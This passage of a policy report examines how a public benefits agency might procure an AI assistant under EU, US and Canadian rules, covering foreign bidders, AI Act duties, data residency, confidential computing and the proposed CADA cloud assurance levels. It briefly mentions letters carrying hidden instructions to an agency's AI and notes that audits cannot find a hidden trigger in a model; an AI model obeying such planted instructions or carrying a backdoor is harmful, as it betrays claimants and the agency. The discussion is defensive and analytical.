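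The Court went further in *CRRC Qingdao Sifang and Others* (2025). In April 2020, Romania's railway authority invited bids for 20 electric trains. A year later, an emergency order limited bidding to companies from the EU and from countries with suitable agreements. A consortium led by a Chinese manufacturer bid two weeks after the order took effect, and the authority rejected it because its leader was based in China. The Court held that Romania had no power to make such a rule, because only the EU can decide in general terms which foreign companies may bid. Until the EU does so, each buyer decides whether to admit such a bidder and may adjust the score of one it admits.

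A national parliament therefore can't ban Chinese companies from all AI tenders, but the benefits agency can turn one away from its own tenders. The proposed Public Procurement Act would introduce an EU-wide rule.

After the rulings, the European Commission advised that buyers need not announce in advance how they will use this freedom and may reject such a bid at any moment. Sanchez-Graells, in *Bordering the irresponsible*, calls this extremely problematic because undisclosed criteria expose officials to pressure and bribery from both sides, and would breach the UN convention against corruption. Roberto Caranta, another procurement scholar, defends the Kolin ruling itself, since countries would have little reason to negotiate access to EU contracts if their companies already had it. Both can be right, and the agency should publish its policy in the tender documents because it loses nothing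 by doing so.

The rulings concern where the bidder is based, which limits their effect on AI. The GPA protects Bidder A because its parent company is American. An EU subsidiary of a Chinese company is an EU company, and *Third-country suppliers in public procurement in the EU* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, notes that its shareholders' nationality doesn't in principle affect its rights. The briefing adds that buyers must examine security concerns case by case and may set strict security requirements. Bidder C, a domestic firm, would keep its rights even if it ran a Chinese open-weight model. CMS considers it unresolved whether a buyer may reject an EU supplier because its *product* comes from outside the EU. An agency worried about a model's training should therefore write a requirement about the model and explain the risk, rather than rely on a rule about bidders.

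### Is it protection in disguise?

China's commerce ministry objected to the "European preference" in the EU's proposed procurement act and urged the EU to follow WTO rules, according to Xinhua's *China urges EU to revise discriminatory clauses in public procurement act proposal* (2026). Tao and Ma (2026), in *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China*, quote Jian Junbo, a scholar at Fudan University, who calls the plan "undoubtedly a protectionist measure". Xinhua is state media, as is the Global Times, which published Tao and Ma's article. The legal complaint is weak because China has not joined the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), and because the main WTO treaties on goods and services exempt government purchasing from their rules on equal treatment.

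American cloud companies would have a better case. The GPA does protect them, and they could argue that Europe is responding to its own low market share and could use milder remedies, such as encryption, tested fallbacks and the right to switch.

The reply is that some risks do depend on who owns the supplier. Encryption and fallbacks can't stop a foreign court from obtaining files that the model has to read, and that danger remains even if the government also hopes to help its own industry. This argument is convincing for a condition on legal control that covers sensitive records and lets any bidder comply by removing the risk. It fails for awarding points based on jobs, factories or research budgets, because a foreign supplier could remove every danger to the service and still lose those points.

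The most likely consequence for an agency is a lawsuit in its own country's courts. Eubelius expects competitors to sue when a buyer uses one of CADA's exceptions. The written risk assessment would then be the agency's main evidence, whether it had excluded a foreign bidder or admitted one.

### Safety duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits. A provider can avoid this classification by showing that its system only does a minor preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. An assistant that suggests benefit decisions based on people's health and income would probably count as high-risk.

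The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and achieve "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have the system assessed against these rules before putting it on the market. For most high-risk uses, including public benefits, the provider does the assessment itself.

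As the deployer, the benefits agency must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes whom the system affects, how it could harm them and what the agency will do if it does. The agency must also register its use of the system, appoint competent people to oversee it, and suspend it if it appears dangerous.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment agreed that year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for benefits and the other uses on the same list. Older systems generally come under the rules only after a significant design change, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. An agency that buys now could therefore run its assistant for more than two years before the high-risk duties apply, unless its contract brings them forward.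 The Act's bans, including one on harmful social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and data protection law already requires an impact assessment for processing this sensitive.

A choice made for sovereignty can change which company has the provider's duties. Bidder C would sell a benefits system under its own name, so it would be the provider, even though another company trained the model. The Act does not require developers of most open-weight models to give firms like C detailed documentation if they release the models under a free and open-source licence. C might then have to vouch for a model whose training data it has never seen. The agency should ask how C plans to do this before treating C as the safe compromise.

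### Safety duties in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies follow OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI and gave agencies until April 2026 to put them in place. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. If a vendor won't reveal its code or data, the agency must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and checking the answers. This is useful when buying a closed model, foreign or American. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt.

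Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound federal departments since 2019, with full compliance due from April 2020. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide alone. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels, and the duties increase with the level. The directive also requires departments to secure the right to inspect and test proprietary systems when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. They have to negotiate that right before they commit to a supplier.

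| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Provider assesses conformity; agency assesses effects on rights and registers its use | Agency tests for expected real-world results and completes an impact assessment | Department publishes its impact assessment and tests for bias; experts review higher-impact systems |
| During use | Trained overseers, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months | Monitoring, trained operators, human intervention | Monitoring; a person makes the final decision at the two highest levels |
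| For claimants | Notice, and an explanation on request | Human review and a chance to appeal | Notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision |
| Main duties apply | From 2 December 2027 | Since April 2026 | Since April 2020 |

None of the three sets a maximum error rate. They require the agency to find out how its system performs, but let it decide how many wrong refusals are too many.

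Calling a purchase a matter of national security can also affect these duties. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and M-25-21 excludes national security systems. A benefits assistant would not qualify for either exclusion, so an official who follows EuroStack in making the security argument for one should say clearly that the argument concerns trade law and leaves the safety duties in place.

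### Why the order matters

CADA's assurance levels and EuroStack's ownership check would control what a public body may procure, while most of the safety duties control what it may use. The EU's rights assessment, the United States' tests and Canada's impact assessment must all be complete before the system goes live, which can be months after the agency signs a contract.

Suppose ownership rules exclude Bidder A, and Bidder B then beats Bidder C on price. The agency signs a contract with B, runs the required tests, and finds that B's system wrongly suggests refusing 5% of valid claims. A is ineligible, C's offer has expired, and a new tender would take most of a year. Officials therefore have strong reasons to accept B's promise to improve the system, and this is probably lawful because the law sets no maximum error rate. In the United States, they might also seek a waiver, arguing that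 delay would disrupt critical operations.

The contrast has exceptions. After December 2027, a system already on the EU market should come with its conformity documents, so the agency can read them before choosing. OMB, in its separate memorandum on buying AI, tells US agencies to test before award where practicable. Sovereignty rules can also take effect late. If a new CADA assessment required an agency to change cloud services, the agency would have at most 12 months to move and would need to repeat its safety tests on the new service.

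These laws do not stop the agency from doing the safety work earlier. It can draft the rights assessment before it writes the specification, ask every bidder for the documents that the AI Act will require, and refuse to sign until the chosen system has passed its tests. Trade law permits this if the tests are the same for everyone.

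## Requiring data to stay in the country

A foreign supplier with a local data centre can usually meet a data residency requirement. Outside Europe, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has also drafted one. But an agency that writes only "data must stay in the country" leaves much undecided, because an AI service produces several kinds of data and suppliers have different reasons for sending each kind abroad.

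| Kind of data | In the benefits assistant | Why it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Claims, medical letters, payslips and the search index built from them | Storage is cheaper elsewhere |
| Prompts and outputs | The text that goes to the model and the suggestion that comes back | The model runs in another region, perhaps only at busy times |
| Logs | Who asked what and when, often with the full prompt | The supplier's security team works abroad |
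| Backups | Spare copies of all of the above | Distance protects against fire, flood and war |
| Fine-tuned weights | The parameters of a model trained further on past claims | The supplier trains models where it has spare chips |
| Remote access | Whatever a support engineer sees on screen | The night shift is in another time zone |

Fine-tuned weights and remote access are easy to overlook. A model fine-tuned on past claims can memorise and repeat passages, so a copy of its weights may contain somebody's diagnosis. An engineer abroad who opens a file to fix a fault can read it even though it stays on a server in the home country. A rule that covers only storage also lets the supplier keep claims in the country but send every prompt to a model overseas.

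The agency also has to decide which territory the data must stay in. For an agency in the EU, that should usually be the whole EU rather than its own country. Since 2019, EU law has banned member states from requiring non-personal data to stay within their own borders, including through procurement, unless public security justifies it. EU data protection law also prevents them from using privacy as a reason to stop personal data from moving within the EU.

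### Foreign orders, keys and confidential computing

The US CLOUD Act can still apply to files stored in a local data centre. Staff at the supplier's headquarters may be able to fetch them over the network they use to run the data centre.

AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud business, says that as of June 2025, no request had led the company to give the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure. This offers some reassurance, but the figure is self-reported and covers only one company's past disclosures. An agency signing a five-year contract needs protection that would still work if the company began disclosing such content.

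An agency can partly protect its data from disclosure orders by holding the encryption keys itself. It creates the keys in its own hardware and encrypts files before they reach the cloud, so a supplier that receives an order can hand over only encrypted files. Cloud companies also sell "customer-managed keys" that sit in the supplier's hardware. The agency can replace or cancel such a key, but it has to trust the supplier's assurance that no employee can extract or misuse it.

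Encryption keys no longer protect a letter once software decrypts it for the model to process, because anyone who can see the computer's memory can then copy the text. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on data while it stays encrypted, but it is still too slow for everyday use with large models.

Confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it with a key held inside the processor, so the machine's owner can't read it. Before the agency sends anything, the processor produces an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the software in that area. The agency's key server compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved and releases the key to the letter only if they match. The software then decrypts the letter, runs the model and encrypts the suggestion, all inside the protected area. If a foreign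 court orders the supplier to add code that copies letters, the fingerprint changes and the agency's server withholds the key.

The agency still has to trust the chip's designer, which is probably American, and whoever inspected the approved software. Physical attacks are a harder problem, because the company the agency distrusts owns the building. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. Few people would go to that trouble for low-value records such as rent receipts, and an order to tamper with hardware would be much more unusual than an order to hand over a file. Confidential computing therefore makes compelled access much harder but not impossible, and it doesn't protect against an order to switch the service off.

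### How residency can weaken security

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, studied "hard" localisation, which forbids the transfer of data to other countries. They examined how a ban on moving personal data would affect each of the 14 groups of security controls in ISO 27002, an international standard. They concluded that it would weaken every group except physical security, which is local anyway.

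Much of the damage comes from separating information that defenders need to see together. Suppose a gang sends letters containing hidden instructions to benefits agencies in five countries. Their common supplier may recognise the campaign only by comparing logs from all five. Those logs contain internet addresses and account names, which can be personal data under EU law, so a strict rule in each country would keep the logs apart while the gang remained free to move between countries.

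A ban also limits who can provide technical support. Many companies offer round-the-clock support by passing work between time zones, and send the hardest problems to a few experts who may all live in one country. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo point out that these experts would have to travel to the data and couldn't take it home on their laptops. Backups in other countries would also become illegal. Small countries would lose the most, since their markets may not support even one world-class data centre, let alone a second for backups.

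A companion paper, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), examines the methods of attackers and defenders. It argues that localisation makes it harder to work out who is attacking and what they are doing, and that localisation restricts penetration testing, in which a buyer hires people to try to break into its systems, when the test would reach data on another continent.

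These conclusions rest on reasoning, as neither paper compares breaches in countries with and without such rules. The count of 13 controls also doesn't measure how badly each would be affected. Many of the examples in the 2025 paper come from comments that trade associations and technology companies sent to European regulators, and Microsoft helped to fund the work. The authors mostly have in mind a multinational with one security team for many countries. A benefits agency whose staff all work in one country would be affected mainly through its supplier, and more with Bidder A than with Bidder B.

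The mechanisms are still convincing, and the paper doesn't conclude that every residency rule is a mistake. It suggests exceptions where a transfer is necessary and proportionate, for example when local staff can't solve a problem. A buyer can use the analysis as a list of what a residency rule should permit.

### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down 551 more to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Officials later raised the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709. The outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and bookings for cremations. The last systems came back after 95 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's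 *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) cites figures from a member of parliament's office showing that only 28 of the 647 systems first counted had a spare server ready to take over, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. Just over half of the 647 systems (352) had a remote backup of any kind.

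The worst loss was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no external backup, because officials considered its storage too large and too slow to copy. Early reports put the number of affected staff at 191,000. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* later put the number of actual users at 125,000 and quoted an official who believed final reports had survived in another system.

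Nothing in these accounts of the fire suggests that a residency rule prevented a backup, so they don't support an argument against residency. The files were lost because everything was kept in one building, and a copy in another South Korean city would have saved them.

The government's remedy also keeps the data in South Korea. 한 (2026), in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, a ZDNet Korea article on the first anniversary of the fire, reports that officials had previously given low grades to systems that affected people's lives, safety and property. They have now regraded about 15,000 systems and set recovery targets ranging from one hour to three weeks. The benefits agency's limit of five working days would roughly match the third of the four grades, which allows one to five days. The main Daejeon systems are to copy their data in real time to a centre in Gongju, and the Daejeon centre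 is due to close by 2030. Gongju is less than 50 kilometres away, which is far enough to protect the copies from a fire but may not be far enough for an earthquake or a war.

### Ukraine's change of law

Before 2022, Ukraine required certain government data to stay on servers inside the country. According to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine*, Russia aimed a cruise missile attack at the government's data centre early in the war and used disk-wiping software against computers on government premises. Ukraine kept its services running by spreading them across data centres elsewhere in Europe.

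Ukrainian public bodies could legally put their systems in foreign clouds only after the invasion began, later than the popular account suggests. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* credits a cloud law that parliament passed a week before the invasion, on 17 February 2022, but that law took effect only on 16 September (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Аналіз регуляторного впливу до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*). The government had to fill the gap with an emergency resolution on 12 March (Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*).

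By then Amazon had spent more than two weeks helping Ukrainian officials download essential data and carry it out of the country on suitcase-sized storage units, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Ukraine managed this in time, but another country might not, so a residency rule should include an emergency exception from the start.

Parliament passed a fuller law on 15 March, and its wording is a useful model. The Verkhovna Rada's *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України щодо забезпечення функціонування інформаційно-комунікаційних систем* lets public bodies store encrypted backups abroad, including in Ukrainian embassies, and run public registers from foreign data centres. It bans storage in occupied territory, in aggressor or sanctioned states, and in countries that belong to military and customs unions with such states. The permission expires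 six months after martial law ends, and the data must be back in Ukraine by then.

The government has since become less keen on bringing all data back to Ukraine. According to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*, more than 100 registers and other systems have moved to the cloud, and a later resolution allows them to stay abroad after the war. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's draft strategy, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, describes a tension between storing data in Ukraine and keeping the state running. It would keep the most critical information in fortified Ukrainian data centres, with Ukraine in full control of the keys, and put the backups in "data embassies". These are sites abroad that a partner country agrees to protect much as it protects an embassy.

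Amazon and Microsoft sell the kind of service that Ukraine moved to, so their praise for the move deserves some scepticism. But missiles can reach every data centre in a country under attack, so a ban on foreign backups is a serious security risk for a country with hostile neighbours.

### What a local copy is good for

Residency helps with safety assurance. If a thief steals claims from a server in the country, domestic police can seize the machine and the regulator can question the staff without asking a foreign government for help. EU data protection law still applies to the agency's data abroad, but enforcing it there is slower.

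Auditors can also visit the building, see who has access to the server room and check that the backup exists. After the fire, South Korea surveyed all 1,459 facilities that run its public systems and found 56 that hadn't separated their lithium batteries as the rules require, 한 reports. An agency would struggle to discover that from a supplier's certificate. But large cloud companies usually offer customers an auditor's report instead of a visit, so the contract has to grant physical access.

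A local copy is most useful when a cable breaks or a supplier withdraws. An AI assistant can keep working if its model, records and login system are all in the country. But if it checks passwords or licences with a server overseas, nobody will be able to open the records when that connection is lost, even though they are stored locally. The agency can check for this during testing by having the supplier cut the foreign connection for a day. Local storage also helps in a contract dispute, because a domestic court can order the data centre's operator to preserve the files.

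These arguments support keeping a copy in the country, but not banning copies abroad. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo distinguish hard localisation from softer rules that require a local copy but also let data leave the country. The remaining objection to foreign copies is that each one is another target for thieves and foreign courts. Encryption largely answers this objection for backups, because no model has to read them. The agency can keep the keys, so the supplier can store the file without being able to open it.

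### Fewer models, and later

A residency requirement also affects which models the agency can buy. Large models need scarce chips, so cloud companies don't install every model in every region. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure documentation described three main options for where data is processed: anywhere in the world, within a zone such as the EU, or within one region. New models were available first under the worldwide option. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer in Frankfurt could reach some newer Claude models only through a setting that spread requests over several EU countries. That setting would comply with a rule that data stay in the EU, but not with a rule that it stay in Germany.

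Processing data locally can also cost more. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the list price for regional processing on Amazon's and Google's clouds was 10% higher than for the worldwide option.

Suppose a new version of Bidder A's model cuts wrongly suggested refusals from 3% of valid claims to 2%, but reaches the agency's region six months late. With 100,000 valid claims a year, the delay means 500 more wrong suggestions. The residency requirement would not cause all of them, because a careful agency would spend some of those months testing the new version anyway.

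A bigger danger is that the agency tests the wrong model. A bidder could demonstrate its newest version through a worldwide service and then supply an older one from the local data centre. The agency should run its tests through the same regional service that caseworkers will use. It should also ask each bidder when its last three versions became available there and when the current one will be withdrawn. Bidders B and C have more freedom because they choose where to run their models, though they still need enough chips inside the permitted area.

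### Wording the rule

A good residency rule keeps readable claims at home. It lets out encrypted backups and the information that defenders need. For the benefits agency, it might look like this:

1. The supplier stores and processes claims, prompts, outputs, search indexes and any model weights trained on claims within the EU.
2. The supplier keeps an encrypted backup at least 500 kilometres from the main site, in a country on the agency's approved list, which may include countries outside the EU. Only the agency holds the keys.
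3. The supplier may send security data abroad to detect, investigate or stop attacks. Security data means internet addresses, device and account identifiers, records of system events and malicious files. It includes the text of a hidden instruction, but not the claimant's details around it.
4. A specialist outside the EU may view a claim only if staff inside the EU can't fix the fault and the agency approves the session. The supplier records the session and blocks copying.
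5. In a war, disaster or prolonged power failure, the head of the agency may let the supplier run the service from the backup country for 90 days at a time.
6. Twice a year, the supplier restores the service from the backup, with the main site disconnected, within five working days.

The approved list works like Ukraine's list of banned territories, but it is safer for an ordinary purchase because it leaves out any country nobody considered. Security data may still be personal data, so sending it outside the EU also needs a legal basis under data protection law. An agency that has ruled out compelled access altogether should delete the fourth clause and have foreign specialists reproduce the fault with invented claims.

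Under the fifth clause, the agency gives up some confidentiality, because the service can't run abroad without decrypting claims there. The agency should choose the backup country with that in mind and decide in advance which claims it would process there first.

The agency should keep copies of the keys in at least two places away from the main site, because if the only set burns with the servers, nobody will be able to open the backup.

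## Requiring freedom from foreign legal control

Data residency does not free a supplier from foreign law, so European governments have begun to test who controls a service as well as where it runs. France was first, with a security qualification for cloud services. The EU argued for years about whether to copy France, then used a similar test in one of its own tenders. CADA would apply such a test to almost every public cloud purchase.

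All these schemes grade cloud services, so they cover the benefits assistant if its supplier delivers it as a cloud service. They would mostly not apply if the agency ran a model on its own machines.

### France's SecNumCloud

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, created SecNumCloud in 2016 as a demanding but conventional security qualification. Assessors examine how a provider encrypts data, controls access and responds to attacks. In 2022, ANSSI added conditions to limit providers' exposure to foreign law. A provider must have its head office in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39%.

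These limits apply to the company, which can still use foreign technology. S3NS, which obtained the qualification in December 2025, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. The French group Thales controls S3NS, and Google Cloud holds a minority stake. An American order to Google should produce nothing useful, because Google can't read the customers' files. But Thales does business in the United States, so an American court might claim jurisdiction over it directly. S3NS also needs Google's updates. If the US government stopped them, the service would keep running but accumulate unfixed security holes.

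Most of SecNumCloud's requirements would make a service safer regardless of who owned it. The shareholding limits address only foreign control. The qualification does not test AI models, so a qualified cloud could host an assistant that wrongly rejects a third of valid claims.

### The dispute over the EU cloud certificate

In 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a single EU-wide cloud security certificate, known as EUCS. The first draft, in December 2020, dealt with security. France wanted the top grade to include conditions like SecNumCloud's, and later drafts included them. Italy and Spain were sympathetic, while the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among the governments that objected. A draft in March 2024 dropped the conditions, and 18 European companies protested, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom.

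The EU has still not adopted the certificate. Both sides had a reasonable case, since foreign courts pose a real threat to confidentiality that a certificate should address, but excluding foreign owners may keep out very secure services. Because a single grade covered both security and ownership, the security tests had to wait until governments agreed about ownership. I know of no clearer European case of a sovereignty dispute delaying safety assurance.

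The European Commission now says the work on EUCS showed that cybersecurity must be kept distinct from sovereignty. CADA therefore has its own sovereignty framework, in which a security certificate is one criterion. Eurosmart (2026), which represents the European cybersecurity industry, describes the framework and the certificate as complementary.

The separation is incomplete because, until EUCS exists, CADA would require providers at the higher levels to use national certification schemes where available. If France counted SecNumCloud as such a scheme, SecNumCloud's shareholding limits would apply again at level 2, even though CADA itself allows foreign ownership at that level.

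### The Commission's €180 million tender

In October 2025 the Commission published its own Cloud Sovereignty Framework and used it in a tender for cloud services to EU institutions, worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework has eight objectives. They cover strategy, law, data and AI, operations, supply chain, technology, security and environmental sustainability. For each objective, a bid receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

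| SEAL | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Foreign companies have exclusive control under foreign law |
| 1 | EU law applies but is hard to enforce in practice |
| 2 | EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| 3 | Europeans have meaningful but incomplete influence, and foreign control is marginal |
| 4 | Europeans have complete control, with no critical foreign dependency |

The Commission set minimum SEAL levels as entry conditions. It excluded any bid that fell short on even one objective, however well the bid did on the others. The remaining bids also earned points through a numerical Sovereignty Score.

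In April 2026 the Commission chose four winners. Two were single companies, STACKIT from Germany and Scaleway from France. The Luxembourg company Post Telecom won with OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, and the Belgian company Proximus won with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral.

The Proximus group's sovereign cloud uses Google's software, which surprised many people. The group could qualify because the framework measures how much control foreigners have, and its minimums allowed foreign technology if Europeans operated it. Thales controls S3NS, which runs the machines. A minimum of SEAL-4 for technology would have excluded the group, because Google still decides how its software develops.

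Separate minimums are a good idea because they stop a provider from making up for weak security with European shareholders. But the framework's objective on data and AI covers who controls the data and the models, not how often a model is wrong, so an EU institution that buys an assistant from one of the four winners still has to test it.

### CADA's four Union assurance levels

CADA would replace this kind of one-off framework with a common one. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria for each level. To reach a given level, a service must also meet the criteria for all lower levels.

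| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Infrastructure and data in the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise | Infrastructure in the EU; customer data too, unless the buyer requires otherwise | As level 2 | Infrastructure in the EU; sensitive data never leaves |
| Personnel | Support from abroad allowed, with safeguards | Staff work in the EU; EU citizens available on request | EU citizens working in the EU | As level 3 |
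| Ownership | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed if the provider can block its effects | No foreign control, except from associated countries | No foreign control |
| Software supply chain | Subcontractors disclosed | Full component list, code audits and a migration plan | As level 2 | Also no foreign control over how software develops |
| Security certificate | None, but state-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" grade | "Substantial" grade | "High" grade |
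| Who checks | The provider | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

**Level 1** mainly requires the provider to have a legal presence in the EU. Its parent can be foreign, but the provider must then guarantee that the parent's home country doesn't require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition is clearly aimed at China, which has required such reports since 2021. It does improve security, because a government that learns of a flaw early can exploit it.

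The provider assesses itself and publishes a statement taking responsibility for the result. A national authority then reviews the evidence, unless the provider is a small or medium-sized business, whose statement is accepted automatically throughout the EU. A small domestic firm could therefore sell a level 1 service that no outsider had examined. Authorities could later fine the firm for a false statement, but that would do little for a claimant whose medical letters had already leaked.

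CADA starts to test control at Level 2. A foreign-owned provider must show that its parent or a foreign government can't read customer data, disrupt the service or make the provider apply foreign sanctions. The Commission suggests that auditors ask for, among other evidence, proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data, even encrypted data. Few American-owned companies could prove that they are legally unable to comply. But the Commission's list of evidence is only indicative, so much would depend on how strictly auditors read it.

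For AI, the way the developer supplies the model also matters. A developer that runs the model itself and sells access to the cloud provider would probably count as a subcontractor, so it would need an establishment, staff and machines in the EU. A developer that hands over a copy of the model looks more like a software supplier. The second arrangement protects the service much better against an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, provided the operator has the right to keep using its copy.

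The level 2 rules on software are useful whatever the owner's nationality. The provider must keep a complete list of its software components, so that it can tell at once whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. It must also block remote features that could sabotage the service, have the source code of security-relevant foreign components audited, and plan a move to other software. The suggested evidence includes tests of that move.

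**Level 3** excludes foreign-controlled providers, subject to the exception for associated countries. Auditors would trace every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes up to its ultimate owners, and look for vetoes, loans and long supply contracts that give similar power. Young AI firms often depend on a foreign investor or cloud company for money and computing capacity, so a domestic bidder could still be foreign-controlled.

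Staff must also be EU citizens. This rule would exclude a Japanese security engineer who has lived in Munich for 20 years, but allow an EU citizen without security clearance to do any work that doesn't involve classified information. It makes scarce specialists harder to hire. Requiring background checks for everyone with access to readable claims would improve security more.

**Level 4** extends the test of control to software. No foreign company may control the design, maintenance or future development of the software's components. Few providers could meet this today. Many European clouds run applications on Kubernetes, an open-source project hosted by an American foundation, and it is unclear how an auditor would treat such projects.

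Even level 4, the highest grade, does not cover hardware. A service could earn it while running entirely on American-designed chips, which are among the hardest components to replace for large AI models.

### Associated countries

At level 3, the Commission could admit providers controlled from a particular foreign country if that country met six conditions. It would need:

1. an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately;
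2. no powers over providers that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data;
3. no powers to make a provider disrupt its service or apply sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise;
4. no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology;
5. a market open to EU cloud services; and
6. equivalent access to its own public cloud contracts.

A provider from an approved country would still need an audit and the protections against foreign interference that apply at level 2.

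The United States has an adequacy decision for companies that join its data privacy framework with the EU. But the CLOUD Act is hard to reconcile with the condition on access to data, and the June 2026 order is an example of both disruption and restricted technology. Other close partners could also struggle to meet the conditions, since many countries have export controls or powers to demand data. If the Commission applied the conditions literally, the list might be very short.

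Open Future worries that the Commission could approve a country after the law has passed, while under geopolitical pressure. Open Future recommends a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. Both would also help buyers judge how likely an approval is to last. The Commission could suspend or repeal an approval if the country's laws changed, and an agency might then need a new supplier halfway through a contract.

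### What an auditor would and wouldn't find

Providers would pay for their own audits at levels 2 to 4. The auditor could not have audited the provider under these rules in the previous ten years or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit, and its fee could not depend on the result. After a positive audit, a national authority would have 60 days to assess the evidence, and other member states would have another 60 to object. The provider would then need a review every year and would have to report any change that might affect its grade.

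It isn't clear whether a new version of an AI model would count as such a change. If it does, reviews could delay improvements. If it doesn't, a service could keep its grade after replacing the component that suggests who gets benefits.

The audits would leave a more serious gap, because none of CADA's criteria covers accuracy or bias. At levels 2 to 4, a rule forbids foreign-operated AI systems from training on data generated by using the service. To check this, an auditor may ask for a model card, which describes a model and the data its developer used to train and validate it. The auditor would use the card to see where data went. Even if it showed that nobody had tested the model on medical letters in the agency's language, the service could still pass.

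A code audit would not find a hidden trigger in a model either. Auditors can read the program that runs the model, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The component list would at best record which model the service uses and who made it.

CADA doesn't have to duplicate the AI Act, so leaving these tests out is defensible. But the name "assurance level" is risky, because a busy official who sees "Union assurance level 3" on an assistant's data sheet could easily take it as evidence that the assistant works.

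Open Future also found a gap in the training rule. The criteria restrict foreign use of data generated by the service, but they don't explicitly protect all customer data or bar a European provider from training on it. The suggested audit evidence partly closes this gap because it includes contract clauses that limit the use of data to delivering the service. An agency should put such a clause in its own contract, especially at level 1, where CADA has no training rule.

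Some of the criteria could reduce security. From level 2, customer support must take place entirely within the EU, and auditors would look for the same in incident response. One criterion lets the buyer allow customer data, including telemetry (automatic records of how a system is running), to leave the EU. Another bars data generated by using the service from leaving "in any case". If the stricter wording prevails, the supplier could not share attack logs with its specialists outside the EU, even with the agency's consent, and the residency clause in the previous section that lets security data out would be unlawful.

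The clause on backups would also cause problems. From level 2, auditors would expect backup and disaster-recovery sites to be in the EU, and at level 4 sensitive data could not leave the EU. Ukraine's experience suggests that a country on the EU's eastern border might one day want an encrypted copy outside the EU. Parliament and the Council could fix both problems with narrow exceptions for security data and for backups whose keys only the buyer holds.

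### Where the bill stands

The European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before the proposed CADA can become law. In November 2026, the two members leading Parliament's work on it presented a draft report. They want to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its technology industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

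Cattan (2026) welcomes the draft in an opinion piece, *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, saying it would close loopholes, make risk assessments more consistent and strengthen the audits. Public bodies would also have to justify choosing closed over open-source software. The full Parliament has not yet settled its position. In the Council, the Irish presidency has produced two sets of amendments, which are not yet public.

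The draft would also extend obligations to private companies. Connect Europe, which represents telecoms operators, welcomes the draft's general direction but urges caution about mandatory sovereignty requirements for private critical operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

One amendment in the draft report comes close to addressing safety assurance. The Commission wanted its planned support centres to spread AI among small firms and public bodies under an "AI first" principle. The amendment would limit this to cases "where AI is demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate" to the user's needs. That wording would be valuable in the purchasing rules, but it applies only to the centres' work, so public buyers would not have to show that the AI they buy meets these conditions.

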